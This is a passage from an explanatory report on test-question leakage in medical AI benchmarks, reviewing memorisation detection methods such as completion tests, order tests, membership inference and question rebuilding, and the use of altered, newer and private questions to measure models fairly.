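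*MeditronFO*'s pipeline may have made such leakage more likely. It gave gpt-oss-120b five existing questions as examples for each new exam-style question. *MeditronFO* describes the search for test questions as a later step, and it removed about 1.9% of the existing questions, so some of the examples may have been test questions. The search also caught 36 synthetic questions that matched MedMCQA's test questions, but looser rewordings could have remained.

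### What open training text makes possible

If the training corpus is public, anyone can repeat the developer's search with a different matching rule, or search for a test that did not exist when the developer trained the model. Researchers can also train otherwise identical models with and without the leaked text to measure its effect on scores directly.

*Olmo 3* reports such an experiment. The search focused on midtraining, a late stage that uses selected, higher-quality text, because models remember text from the end of training best. It found complete copies of the validation or test sets of several benchmarks in existing public datasets. The experiment then compared two versions of the model, each trained on 100 billion tokens, one with the matching text and one without it.

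Removing the matches substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. Part of that drop may have occurred because the team also removed the benchmarks' official training questions, more than 60,000 of them for DROP, which left the model fewer examples to learn from. On a hard programming test, both versions of the model scored close to zero. All of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked, yet the version trained without the leaked problems scored higher. The developers cite another open-model project's explanation that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. Finding test questions in the training text therefore does not show that a score is too high, or by how much.

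The search used for *Olmo 3* needed several corrections. An early version failed to remove SQuAD because of an error in preparing the text. It also handled DROP badly because each item is a short question about a long passage. The developers fixed this by matching questions, answers and passages separately. PubMedQA has a similar format, so a search for medical test questions could fail in the same way. Outsiders could find such errors because the developers published the search software and settings along with the data.

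The fully open medical models are not yet among the strongest. The Apertus version of MeditronFO with 70 billion weights averaged 54.6% on five medical benchmarks, up from 48.4% for its base model, while MedGemma-27B averaged 63.8%. Some of MedGemma's lead could come from inherited leakage, but nobody outside Google can measure how much without its training text.

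## Testing for memorisation when the training data are secret

When the training text is secret, outsiders can still test the model for signs that it was trained on a benchmark. A model trained many times on the same text can sometimes reproduce it word for word, and usually gives it a higher probability than it otherwise would.

Some of these tests need only the model's replies, while others need the probability the model gives to each token of a text the tester supplies. A tester can calculate these probabilities for any model with public weights, but companies that sell access to closed models often withhold them.

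| Test | What the tester supplies | Sign that the model has seen the material | Needs probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | First half of a question | The model writes the real second half, almost word for word | No |
| Question order | The whole benchmark, in its published order and shuffled | The published order is clearly more probable | Yes |
| Option order | One question with its options in every possible order | The published order is the most probable | Yes |
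| Membership inference | One passage | Even the least likely words are fairly probable | Yes |
| Rebuilding | The answer options alone | The model writes a question that matches the original | No |

### Completing a question from its first half

The best-known completion test in medicine is the memorisation effects Levenshtein detector (MELD), which *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* introduced in 2023. The tester cuts a question in half, gives the model the first half and lets it write as many tokens as the second half contains. Software then counts the edits that would turn the model's text into the real second half, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character:

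$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{edits needed}}{\text{characters in the longer text}}$$

A similarity of 0.95 or more counts as a near-exact match. The second half of the invented chest-pain question from the previous section has 79 characters: "His neck veins are distended and his lungs are clear. Which drug must he avoid?" If a model's only mistake is to write "but" for "and", its text differs by three character edits and the similarity is 0.96, a near-exact match. If its only mistake is "medicine" for "drug", its text differs by seven edits and the similarity is 0.92, which is too low.

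GPT-4 reproduced 17% of the questions in SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test, with 99% overlap, so the method can find memorised text. On official practice material for the US medical licensing exam, it did not reproduce any question with even 50% overlap. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* concludes that the exam questions were probably not in GPT-4's training data, partly because they were behind a paywall. However, its appendix shows that only the 2,173 self-assessment questions had to be bought. The sample exam came from files on the exam's public website.

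A long, near-exact match is strong evidence that the model saw the question in training, because a model is very unlikely to guess a patient's exact age, symptoms and test results. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because picking the right option from four requires remembering far less than reciting the question, so a model could benefit from a leaked question that it cannot reproduce. The paper describes MELD as having high precision but unknown recall, meaning that its matches are usually right but nobody knows how many memorised questions it misses.

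Other medical researchers soon adopted the method. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) used it for a plastic surgery training exam. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) applied a variant to seven models and found similarities of about 20–24%, with no question reaching 50%. As the paper describes it, this variant compares the model's answer with the question it was given rather than with a hidden second half. A model that had memorised the answer could give it without repeating the question, so the low similarities are little evidence against leakage.

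A related test, guided completion, checks whether a model completes a question better when told which benchmark it comes from. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the first halves of 180 long questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set of practice cases for the US licensing exam. One prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact ending, and the other only called the text a medical exam question. A model that had memorised the benchmark under its name should do better with the first prompt. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average overlap with the real ending was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it.

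Near-verbatim endings were rare, at 10 out of 2,160 with the name and 4 out of 2,160 without. Some of these may not have been memorised, because a shared run of 13 words was enough to count and the stock question "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in management?" is already 12 words long. This is fairly good evidence that these models cannot recite much of the benchmarks, but they may still have learned from them.

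### Preferring the published order

The order of the questions in a benchmark file usually has no meaning, so a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order about the same probability as any other. If it assigns the published order a clearly higher probability, it was probably trained on the file. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

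In the simplest version, the tester joins all the questions into one long text and calculates its probability under the model, then does the same for many shuffled copies. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled copies more probable than the original}}{1+\text{number of shuffled copies}}$$

If the model assigns a higher probability to two of 99 shuffled copies than to the original, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. A result this extreme would occur about 3% of the time if the model had never seen the file.

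This version needs a huge number of shuffles to produce a very small p-value. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into 50 groups of neighbouring questions, which for MedQA would mean about 25 questions per group. Within each group, they compared the probability of the published order with the average for about 50 shuffled orders. They then tested whether the published order was more probable on average across the groups.

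The test was checked on a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on text that included ten benchmarks, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. It easily detected every benchmark that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. It showed little evidence of widespread leakage in four public models.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) got the opposite result with the same test on multilingual benchmarks, flagging every 7-billion-parameter model except the base version of Gemma. The two studies used different benchmarks, so both could be right, but the test can also give false alarms if the published order is not arbitrary. For example, some benchmarks group questions about the same passage, and a model may assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file. MedQA's makers split their questions at random, which should reduce this problem but does not guarantee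 a random order within the test file.

The order test can also miss leakage, because the file's original order is lost when a quiz website copies questions individually or a developer shuffles them before training. This is a serious problem for medical exams, whose questions circulate separately on many websites.

Testers can get around part of the problem by shuffling the options within a single question. Four options can appear in 24 orders. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) counts a question as leaked if the model gives the published order a higher probability than any of the other 23. To test this method, Ni, Kong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on half of a set of 1,000 MMLU questions and tried to tell the halves apart. They did the same with Qwen2-7B and CMMLU, a Chinese general knowledge test.

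| Times the model trained on the questions | Llama 2, MMLU: correctly classified | Qwen2, CMMLU: correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 88.6% | 96.6% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. After one round of training, the method caught 62% of the trained questions with Llama and 26% with Qwen. The published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 20% of the untrained questions with Llama and 6% with Qwen. If all 24 orders were equally likely, chance would flag about 4%. One possible reason for the higher rates is that Llama had already seen some of the "untrained" questions in its original pre-training. Another is that options often have a natural order, such as drug doses from lowest to highest or "none of the above" at the end.

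If a developer might have shuffled the answer options before training, the tester doesn't know which order the model would have seen. For this case, Ni and colleagues checked whether any order had an unusually high probability. This method did no better than guessing after one round of training, but reached 80–85% after ten rounds with the best setting.

They also tested 35 open models on four benchmarks, including CMB, a Chinese medical exam set, and found the most signs of leakage in the Qwen family. This matters for specialised models because several, including HuatuoGPT-o1 and MedPsy, were built on Qwen. But because the Llama experiment produced false alarms, the share of flagged questions is only a rough guide to the share that leaked.

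### Membership inference from word probabilities

Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A popular method is Min-K% Prob, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It rests on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a familiar text contains fewer. The software finds the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

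$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $S$ is the set of least probable tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_i$ after reading the ones before it. Shi and colleagues set $k$ to 20. Suppose that each word in "His neck veins are distended and his lungs are clear" is one token. The sentence has ten tokens, so only the two least probable count:

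| Model | Probability of "neck" | Probability of "lungs" | Lowest probability among the other words | Min-20% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | (ln 0.20 + ln 0.30) / 2 = −1.41 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | (ln 0.02 + ln 0.05) / 2 = −3.45 |

With a threshold of −2.5, the tester would conclude that model A had trained on the sentence and model B had not. But model A could have learned from other text that doctors often mention the neck veins and lungs together. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to flag unseen text made of common words. Medical exam questions are full of stock phrases, so they are likely to cause this error.

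Shi and colleagues' early results were encouraging. Min-K% distinguished Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, which the models had probably trained on, from pages about events from 2023 onwards with an average AUROC of 0.72. In another experiment, they added questions from four benchmarks to the text used to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model further. Min-K% distinguished these questions from ones that hadn't been added with an average AUROC of 0.86. Averaging over all the tokens did nearly as well, at 0.84.

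The planted questions were unusually easy to detect because the extra training used only 27 million tokens and a high learning rate, which makes each example change the weights more. With a learning rate ten times lower, the AUROC for one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

A worse problem with the Wikipedia result was that the method detected the age of the text, perhaps through the topics and names it contained. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared newer pages with older ones held out of the model's training data. The method still separated the two groups, although the model had trained on neither.

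Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed this difference in dates in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that the methods did little better than guessing. They tested five methods on the Pythia models, which have public training data and up to 12 billion weights. On articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, Min-K% had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. The best method, which compares the model with another language model, reached only 0.56 on those articles.

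Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Most models are trained on each text about once, among billions of others, which leaves little trace, and unseen texts overlap heavily with the training data. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in unseen PubMed Central articles also appeared in the training data. The methods also often classified slightly edited training texts as unseen. An edited copy of an exam question in the training data could therefore leak the answer without being detected.

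A stronger method does better, but it would be too expensive for any outsider to use on a frontier model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, each on a different random half of the same text collection. For any passage, they could then compare models trained on it with models that were not. Even so, the AUROC stayed below 0.70 when the target model was trained on each text once, and was 0.55 for their largest model, with 1 billion weights. When a 44-million-weight model was trained on half as much text, with each text repeated twice, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Repetition makes detection easier, so test questions repeated several times in a specialised model's fine-tuning should be easier to detect than a single copy in pre-training.

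Newer methods have the same difficulties. *Gap-K%* (2026) still describes the signal from text seen only a few times as weak, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that near-duplicates make it harder to distinguish seen from unseen text.

### Fourteen models and three versions of a test

Nananukul and Kejriwal needed a test that would work on closed models. They tested fourteen models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers, including Google's specialised MedGemma 4B and 27B, plus two open general models. The 3,076 questions came from MedQA (1,273), MedMCQA (1,000), PubMedQA (500) and MedBullets (303).

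Each model faced three versions of the test. In the standard version, it saw the question and the options. In the second version, it saw only the question and had to write an answer. In the third version, it saw only the options and had to write the question. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether the answers and rebuilt questions matched the originals. The second and third versions left out PubMedQA, because its options are always yes, no and maybe. The main results for these versions cover 2,576 questions and twelve of the models:

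| Model | Correct with options | Correct without options | Fall in points | Questions rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 25.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 21.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 17.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 20.9% |
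| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 17.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 13.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 15.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 9.3% |
| Mean | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 18.0% |

Of the two added models, GPT-OSS 120B scored 27.1 points lower without the answer options and reconstructed 21.5% of the questions, while Qwen 3.5 35B scored 30.1 points lower and reconstructed 18.4%.

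### Does rebuilding a question show memory?

A model may reconstruct a question by deduction rather than from memory, as Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge. If the answer options are nitroglycerin, aspirin, heparin and morphine, a model that knows cardiology could guess that the question is about a heart attack, and perhaps that it asks which drug to avoid.

The study's own checks suggest that most of the successes came from deduction rather than memory. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 120 rebuilt questions that the judge had accepted, in two separate runs. Both runs rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found any that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check could easily have missed memorised details, though, because the models that rebuilt the questions were instructed to write a minimal question and not to invent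 details about the patient.

Models with higher multiple-choice scores also tended to have higher rebuilding rates, with a correlation of 0.87 across the twelve models. They might have seen more of the benchmarks, but more capable models would also be better at deducing a question from its options, and the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The rates at which MedGemma rebuilt test questions do not suggest that medical training exposed it to more of them than its rivals had seen. MedGemma 27B rebuilt fewer questions than Mistral Large 3, although it scored slightly higher on the standard test. This evidence is weak because a model can fail to rebuild a question it has seen. The study also did not test Gemma 3, MedGemma's base model, which would have been the most useful comparison.

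The models scored higher on questions they could rebuild than on the others, by 7.4 percentage points with answer options (88.4% against 81.0%) and by 14.5 points without them (62.9% against 48.4%). The gap widened largely because it is measured in percentage points, so the increase is weak evidence that memory matters more without options. With options, the models gave 7.6 right answers for every wrong one on the questions they could rebuild and 4.3 on the others. Without options, they gave 1.7 and 0.94. In both cases, the odds of a right answer were about 1.8 times as high on the questions they could rebuild.

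A further analysis in the supplement considerably weakens the case for memorisation. It compared different models on the same question, so differences in question difficulty could not affect the result. Models that could rebuild a question were hardly more likely to answer it correctly than models that could not (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). The 7.4-point gap therefore seems to exist mainly because some questions are easier both to rebuild and to answer. Memorisation is still possible, because this analysis would also find no effect if all the models had memorised the same popular questions.

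Faulty answer keys can also help show whether a model has memorised a test. All twelve models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models agreed on the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys, with a second review of every key it questioned, and judged 18 of the 107 to be plainly wrong and 47 to be outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. A model that had memorised the key would have given the official answer even where it was faulty. None of the twelve did, so they had probably not memorised the key for these questions. This is only weak evidence about the rest of the test, because the 107 questions were selected because every model missed them.

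### Why scores fall without the options

Every model did much worse without the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options, such as ruling out implausible ones, rather than medical knowledge. They are probably right to some extent, but the effect is smaller than the 31-point fall suggests.

Guessing accounts for some of the fall. If a model can correctly answer 76.4% of the questions without seeing the options, and picks at random from four options on the rest, it scores 82.3%. Removing the options would then lower its score by about six points.

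Some questions also cannot be answered properly without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, but many statements about that tooth are true, and only the options show which one the examiner had in mind. The study does not describe removing such questions, so a model could give a medically correct answer and still be marked wrong. MedMCQA had the largest average fall, from 76.3% to 40.7%, which fits this explanation.

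The two MedGemma models' scores fell the most. MedGemma 27B scored higher than Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick with the options, but lower than both without them. The study suggests that medically trained models rely more on the options than general models do. This would be an important weakness, because real cases do not come with four possible diagnoses to choose from.

However, the evidence comes from two models of the same family, and the pattern varies between benchmarks. On MedBullets, the general models Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest falls, at 35.3 and 34.7 points. MedGemma 27B lost 32.3 points there, and MedGemma 4B lost 28.4, the same as the average model. Google had trained MedGemma on the official training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA, which may have raised its multiple-choice scores on those two exams in particular.

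The amount of reasoning may also have differed. The recorded token counts, which cover both prompts and replies, imply that MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with the options and 180 without them. MedGemma 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B also used about 90% fewer tokens without the options, and these three models had the largest falls in accuracy. Qwen 3.7 Plus used only about a quarter fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by less than the average. Some of the difference in tokens comes from PubMedQA's long abstracts, which were only in the standard version, but they affected every model. MedGemma may therefore have done worse because it reasoned less rather than because it needed the options. A fair test would allow every model the same amount of reasoning and include MedGemma's base model.

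The grading seems sound. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts on written answers, agreed with 49 and rated the other as borderline. A model that had memorised a question and the text of its answer could repeat that answer without seeing the options. The large falls therefore suggest that the models had not memorised most of the answers in this form, though they could still have memorised the option letters.

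### What a positive or negative result can establish

To prove that a model has seen a text, a tester needs to know how often the test would flag a model that had not seen it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that membership inference usually cannot establish this false-alarm rate. Measuring it reliably would require training the same model again without the text, which nobody outside the company can do. Using newer texts instead leads to the error in the Wikipedia experiment.

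The paper describes exceptions in which the evidence can be sound. One uses a random string that the benchmark's makers put in their files, like the marker strings described earlier. If they drew it at random from a large set of equally plausible strings, a tester can compare its probability under the model with those of 999 others drawn the same way. If the model had never seen the files, the real string would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most probable. The question-order test works on the same principle, provided the benchmark's makers shuffled the questions before publishing them. It is also good evidence if the model recites a long, distinctive passage.

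Even these results establish only that the model was trained on the material, not how much this raised its score. Some models in the planting experiments forgot leaked questions almost completely.

A negative result cannot prove that a model has not seen a benchmark. The model may have seen the questions reworded, translated or with their options shuffled, or it may remember the answers without the wording. Memorisation tests could therefore support OpenEvidence's objection to the NYU study, for example if a frontier model recited MedQA questions, but they could not refute it. To find out whether a model can answer questions it has not seen, researchers have to alter the existing questions or write new ones.

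## Altered, new and private test questions

Testers can alter known questions, since a model that has memorised the originals may fail on changed versions. They can also collect questions written after the model's training ended, which it cannot have memorised, or keep their questions private. All three methods make memorised answers less useful, but they can also make the test harder or easier, which makes the results harder to interpret.

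### Replacing the right answer

One way to alter a question is to remove the answer that a model could have memorised. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions, such as "Reassurance" in one of them, with "None of the other answers". A model that can reason through the case should reject the remaining options and choose the new one.

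A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six general-purpose models answered both versions of these 68, with instructions to reason step by step. The table shows the two models with the smallest falls and the one with the largest:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
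| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three models lost 26 to 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that was reasoning would have scored the same on both versions, so the drops suggest that the models were matching familiar patterns.

This argument is too strong, because the altered questions are harder even for someone who has never seen the originals. Suppose a model gives the right option a 50% chance of being the best and the runner-up 30%. It answers the original question correctly. Once the right option is gone, it has to decide whether the runner-up is good enough, and a question that asks for the "most appropriate" step does not say how good that is. The clinician's check suggests that this is a real difficulty, since 32 of the 100 altered questions did not make it into the test. The two models built to reason also lost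 the least, which fits extra difficulty at least as well as it fits memorisation. (Withholding all the options, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did, has the same problem.)

Bedi and colleagues did not make the same change to questions that the models could not have seen, which would have been a better experiment. If scores had fallen just as far on those questions, memorisation would not explain the drop.

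Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) made MedQA harder in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. They kept only the questions that a model had first answered correctly and told it that more than one option could be right. They then changed the questions, for example by replacing the correct option with a negation or adding sentences that made a wrong answer seem common. This is useful for measuring how easily such changes make a model answer wrongly, but it is a poor test of leakage.

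Keeping only the questions a model answered correctly also tends to lower its score on a new version of them. Suppose a model reliably answers 80 of 100 questions and guesses the other 20 from four options, getting five right. The tester keeps those 85 questions and writes a new version that is exactly as hard. The model still answers the 80 correctly but guesses only one or two of the other five, so its score drops from 100% to about 96% without any memorisation.

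Swapping brand and generic drug names, such as Advil for ibuprofen, is a smaller change because the patient and the right answer stay the same. According to *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Gallifant and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on MedQA and MedMCQA fell after such swaps. The drop is better evidence that models depend on familiar wording, but it could also occur because a model has learned more about a drug under one name than the other. A tester can check for this by separately asking the model which generic drug each brand name refers to.

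### Removing the image

Some questions depend on an X-ray or a photograph. If a model's score on them stays too high after the tester removes the image, that is a warning sign, because the model must be using something else to answer correctly.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a preprint from Microsoft, tried this with 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed required the image. Topol (2026) announced what appears to be the same stress test in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026, with Claude 3.5 among the models. The preprint gives these scores for GPT-5, where guessing would get 20%:

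| Version of the questions | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each scored almost twice as high as guessing would. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is arguably what a doctor would want it to do when the image is missing.

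Replacing the wrong options helps a little, but cannot settle whether the high scores came from memorised answers or from picking whichever diagnosis is most common in such quizzes. The right answer was still on the list, so a model that had linked the question itself to its answer should have picked it. GPT-5's score instead fell to the level of random guessing, so it had probably relied on the original set of options. But it could still have memorised some of the questions, because those that ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" can be recognised only by their options.

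With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score by almost 25 points, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. Altering a question can therefore make it much easier or harder.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Memorising the original answers would cause such a fall, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. Counting how often the models still gave the old answer would separate these two explanations better than the fall in accuracy does.

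The results from Bedi's and Gu's teams give reasons to distrust high scores in general. But neither team tested medical models, so the results do not show whether general-purpose or specialised models rely more on memory.

A gap between scores on two different tests is even harder to interpret. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on medical exams but at most 44.8% on BRIDGE, the benchmark of real clinical text. The exam questions may have leaked into training data, but the BRIDGE tasks are also different and probably harder, so the gap can't be used to estimate leakage.

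### Questions newer than the model

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese. It keeps text-only posts from January 2023 onwards that have at least one reply from a verified physician. One language model extracts the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice. A second checks the advice against guidelines and research, and discards the case if any part of the advice contradicts them. A third removes cases that contain details missing from the original discussion.

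Another model then turns the physician's advice into marking criteria, about six per case, with weights from −10 to +10 as in HealthBench. GPT-4.1 grades the responses. The first version, from February 2026, has 2,756 cases. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 50 and approved nearly all of them, but GPT-4.1's scores correlated only moderately with the physicians' (0.54).

Yan and colleagues count a case as new to a model if it was posted after the model's training cut-off, or after its release date if the company has not disclosed a cut-off. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on the new cases than on the full set. The largest fall was 4.0 points, for the general-purpose model Kimi-K2. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mixture of leakage and outdated medical knowledge.

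Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on the newer cases than on the full set, compared with the half or so expected if newer cases made no difference. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks, because the models answered many of the same new cases. If those cases happened to be harder, nearly every model would score lower, whether or not it had trained on the old ones. The comparison also understates any real gap between old and new cases, because the full set includes the new ones.

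To test the role of outdated knowledge, the team let six models retrieve medical literature while answering cases from January 2026. All six improved. Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2 rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%. The literature might have helped just as much with the old cases, which the team did not test this way.

Other researchers have looked for leakage by comparing models' accuracy on case reports from different years. *DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,113 difficult diagnoses from case reports in ten medical journals. In a pilot study with 690 reports from 2022 to 2024, the accuracy of the main general models hardly changed from year to year. Baichuan-M1, a medical model with 14 billion weights, did slightly worse on the 2024 reports, which Zhu and colleagues took as a sign that earlier reports had leaked into its training data.

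That is weak evidence, because the pilot had only about 200 reports per year. For a model that solves 30% of such cases, the difference between two years has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so a slight fall could easily be due to chance.

No model showed a clear trend over a decade on the finished benchmark, but this is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems. While building the benchmark, the team removed every case that Baichuan-M1, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o solved in either of two attempts, which would have removed most cases these models had memorised. The filter also lowers their scores relative to other models, so the benchmark cannot fairly rank Baichuan-M1 against o3, which came first with 51.1%.

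*PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) contains 20,785 questions from Iranian medical exams held between 2011 and 2024. The exams come as PDF files that are hard for web crawlers to collect, and an online search for a sample of fewer than 50 questions found few copies. Most of the models were too old to have seen the 2023 and 2024 exams, and accuracy on those exams was about the same as on earlier ones.

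It did dip for the 2020 and 2021 exams. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues suggest that examiners set harder questions during the pandemic because candidates had more time to study. Their explanation is plausible, and it shows the main weakness of year-by-year comparisons. If the exams had become harder in 2023 instead, the dip would have looked like leakage.

### Comparing how far two models fall

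A tester can remove a shared change in difficulty by giving the same old and new questions to a general and a specialised model. If $G$ is the general model's score and $S$ the specialised model's, the useful figure is the difference between their falls:

$$D=(G_{\text{old}}-G_{\text{new}})-(S_{\text{old}}-S_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose the scores are these:

| Hypothetical model | Old questions | New questions | Fall in points |
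|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Specialised | 84% | 79% | 5 |

Here $D$ is 10 − 5, or 5 points. The general model's lead has shrunk from six points to one.

To see why difficulty cancels, let $h$ be the number of points that both models lose because the new questions are harder, and let $\ell_G$ and $\ell_S$ be the points that leakage adds to each model's old score. The general model falls by $h+\ell_G$ and the specialised one by $h+\ell_S$, so

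$$D=(h+\ell_G)-(h+\ell_S)=\ell_G-\ell_S$$

If the difficulty of the new questions alone lowers both models' scores by four points, leakage must have added six points to the general model's old score and one point to the specialised model's. If it lowers them by two points, leakage must have added eight and three. The tester cannot tell which is true, but leakage added five more points to the general model's score than to the specialised model's in either case.

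$D$ therefore measures only how much more one model gained from leakage than the other. If leakage inflated both models' old scores by ten points, $D$ would still be zero.

The method also assumes that the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models. This assumption can fail if one model's score is already close to perfect, or if the new questions concern a drug approved after the older model's training ended. Many specialised models are built on old base models, so a tester could mistake their outdated knowledge for leakage.

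$D$ is also subject to chance error, because it depends on four scores. With 500 old and 500 new questions, and two models that disagree on a fifth of them, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so the five-point result in the example would be inconclusive.

LiveMedBench has figures that allow a rough version of this comparison, with the full set in place of the old cases. The only specialised model among them is Baichuan-M3:

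| Model | Full set | January 2026 cases | Fall in points | Fall minus Baichuan-M3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 1.1 | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 6.8 | 5.7 |

All five general models' scores fell further than Baichuan-M3's, and Grok's lead over it disappeared. This is what we would expect if OpenEvidence's objection to the NYU study were right, but the evidence is weak. Baichuan-M3 dates from January 2026, so its training data may include some of that month's cases. The benchmark also averages only about 75 cases a month, so if January was typical, chance could produce differences of several points. GPT-5.2's lead over Baichuan-M3 shrank only from 13.6 points to 12.3, so leakage of older cases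 is unlikely to be the main reason for that lead.

### Web search, late updates and ageing tests

New questions lose their value if the model can look up the answers. LiveMedBench takes its cases from public websites that show the physician's advice alongside the question.

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much a search can reveal. The team wrote 639 questions about patients whose treatment falls outside standard guidelines, based on case reports published after 2022. Claude 4 Opus then changed details such as the patient's age, the medical terms and unrelated illnesses, so that no question matched its source. In one experiment, the models could draw on 53,617 case reports, including the originals.

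The changes did little to hide the source, because the best search method still ranked the original report first for 64% of the questions. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval and 82% with five retrieved reports. Lee and colleagues wanted to show that retrieval helps with rare cases, and it clearly does. But letting a model search this way would spoil a test of what it can do on its own, and turning search off in a clinical tool would disable much of the product. A fair test of a clinical tool therefore needs unpublished questions.

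Training cut-offs are less precise than they look. LiveMedBench lists a cut-off of August 2025 for GPT-5.2, but Lee and colleagues used a version dated December, and OpenAI could have fine-tuned the model on newer text in between. Companies also update products without changing the name, as OpenEvidence does. The safest approach is to use cases that appeared after the model's release and to record the date of every run.

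Published tests also become less useful over time. Once LiveMedBench releases a case, later models can train on it. Collecting new cases every week solves this, but a model evaluated in March is then tested on different questions from one evaluated in September. Comparing them requires rerunning the older model, which is impossible if the company has withdrawn it. Medical practice also changes. Lee and colleagues expect some of the unusual treatments in their questions to enter standard guidelines within a few years, and those questions would then no longer test rare knowledge.

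### Sealed tests

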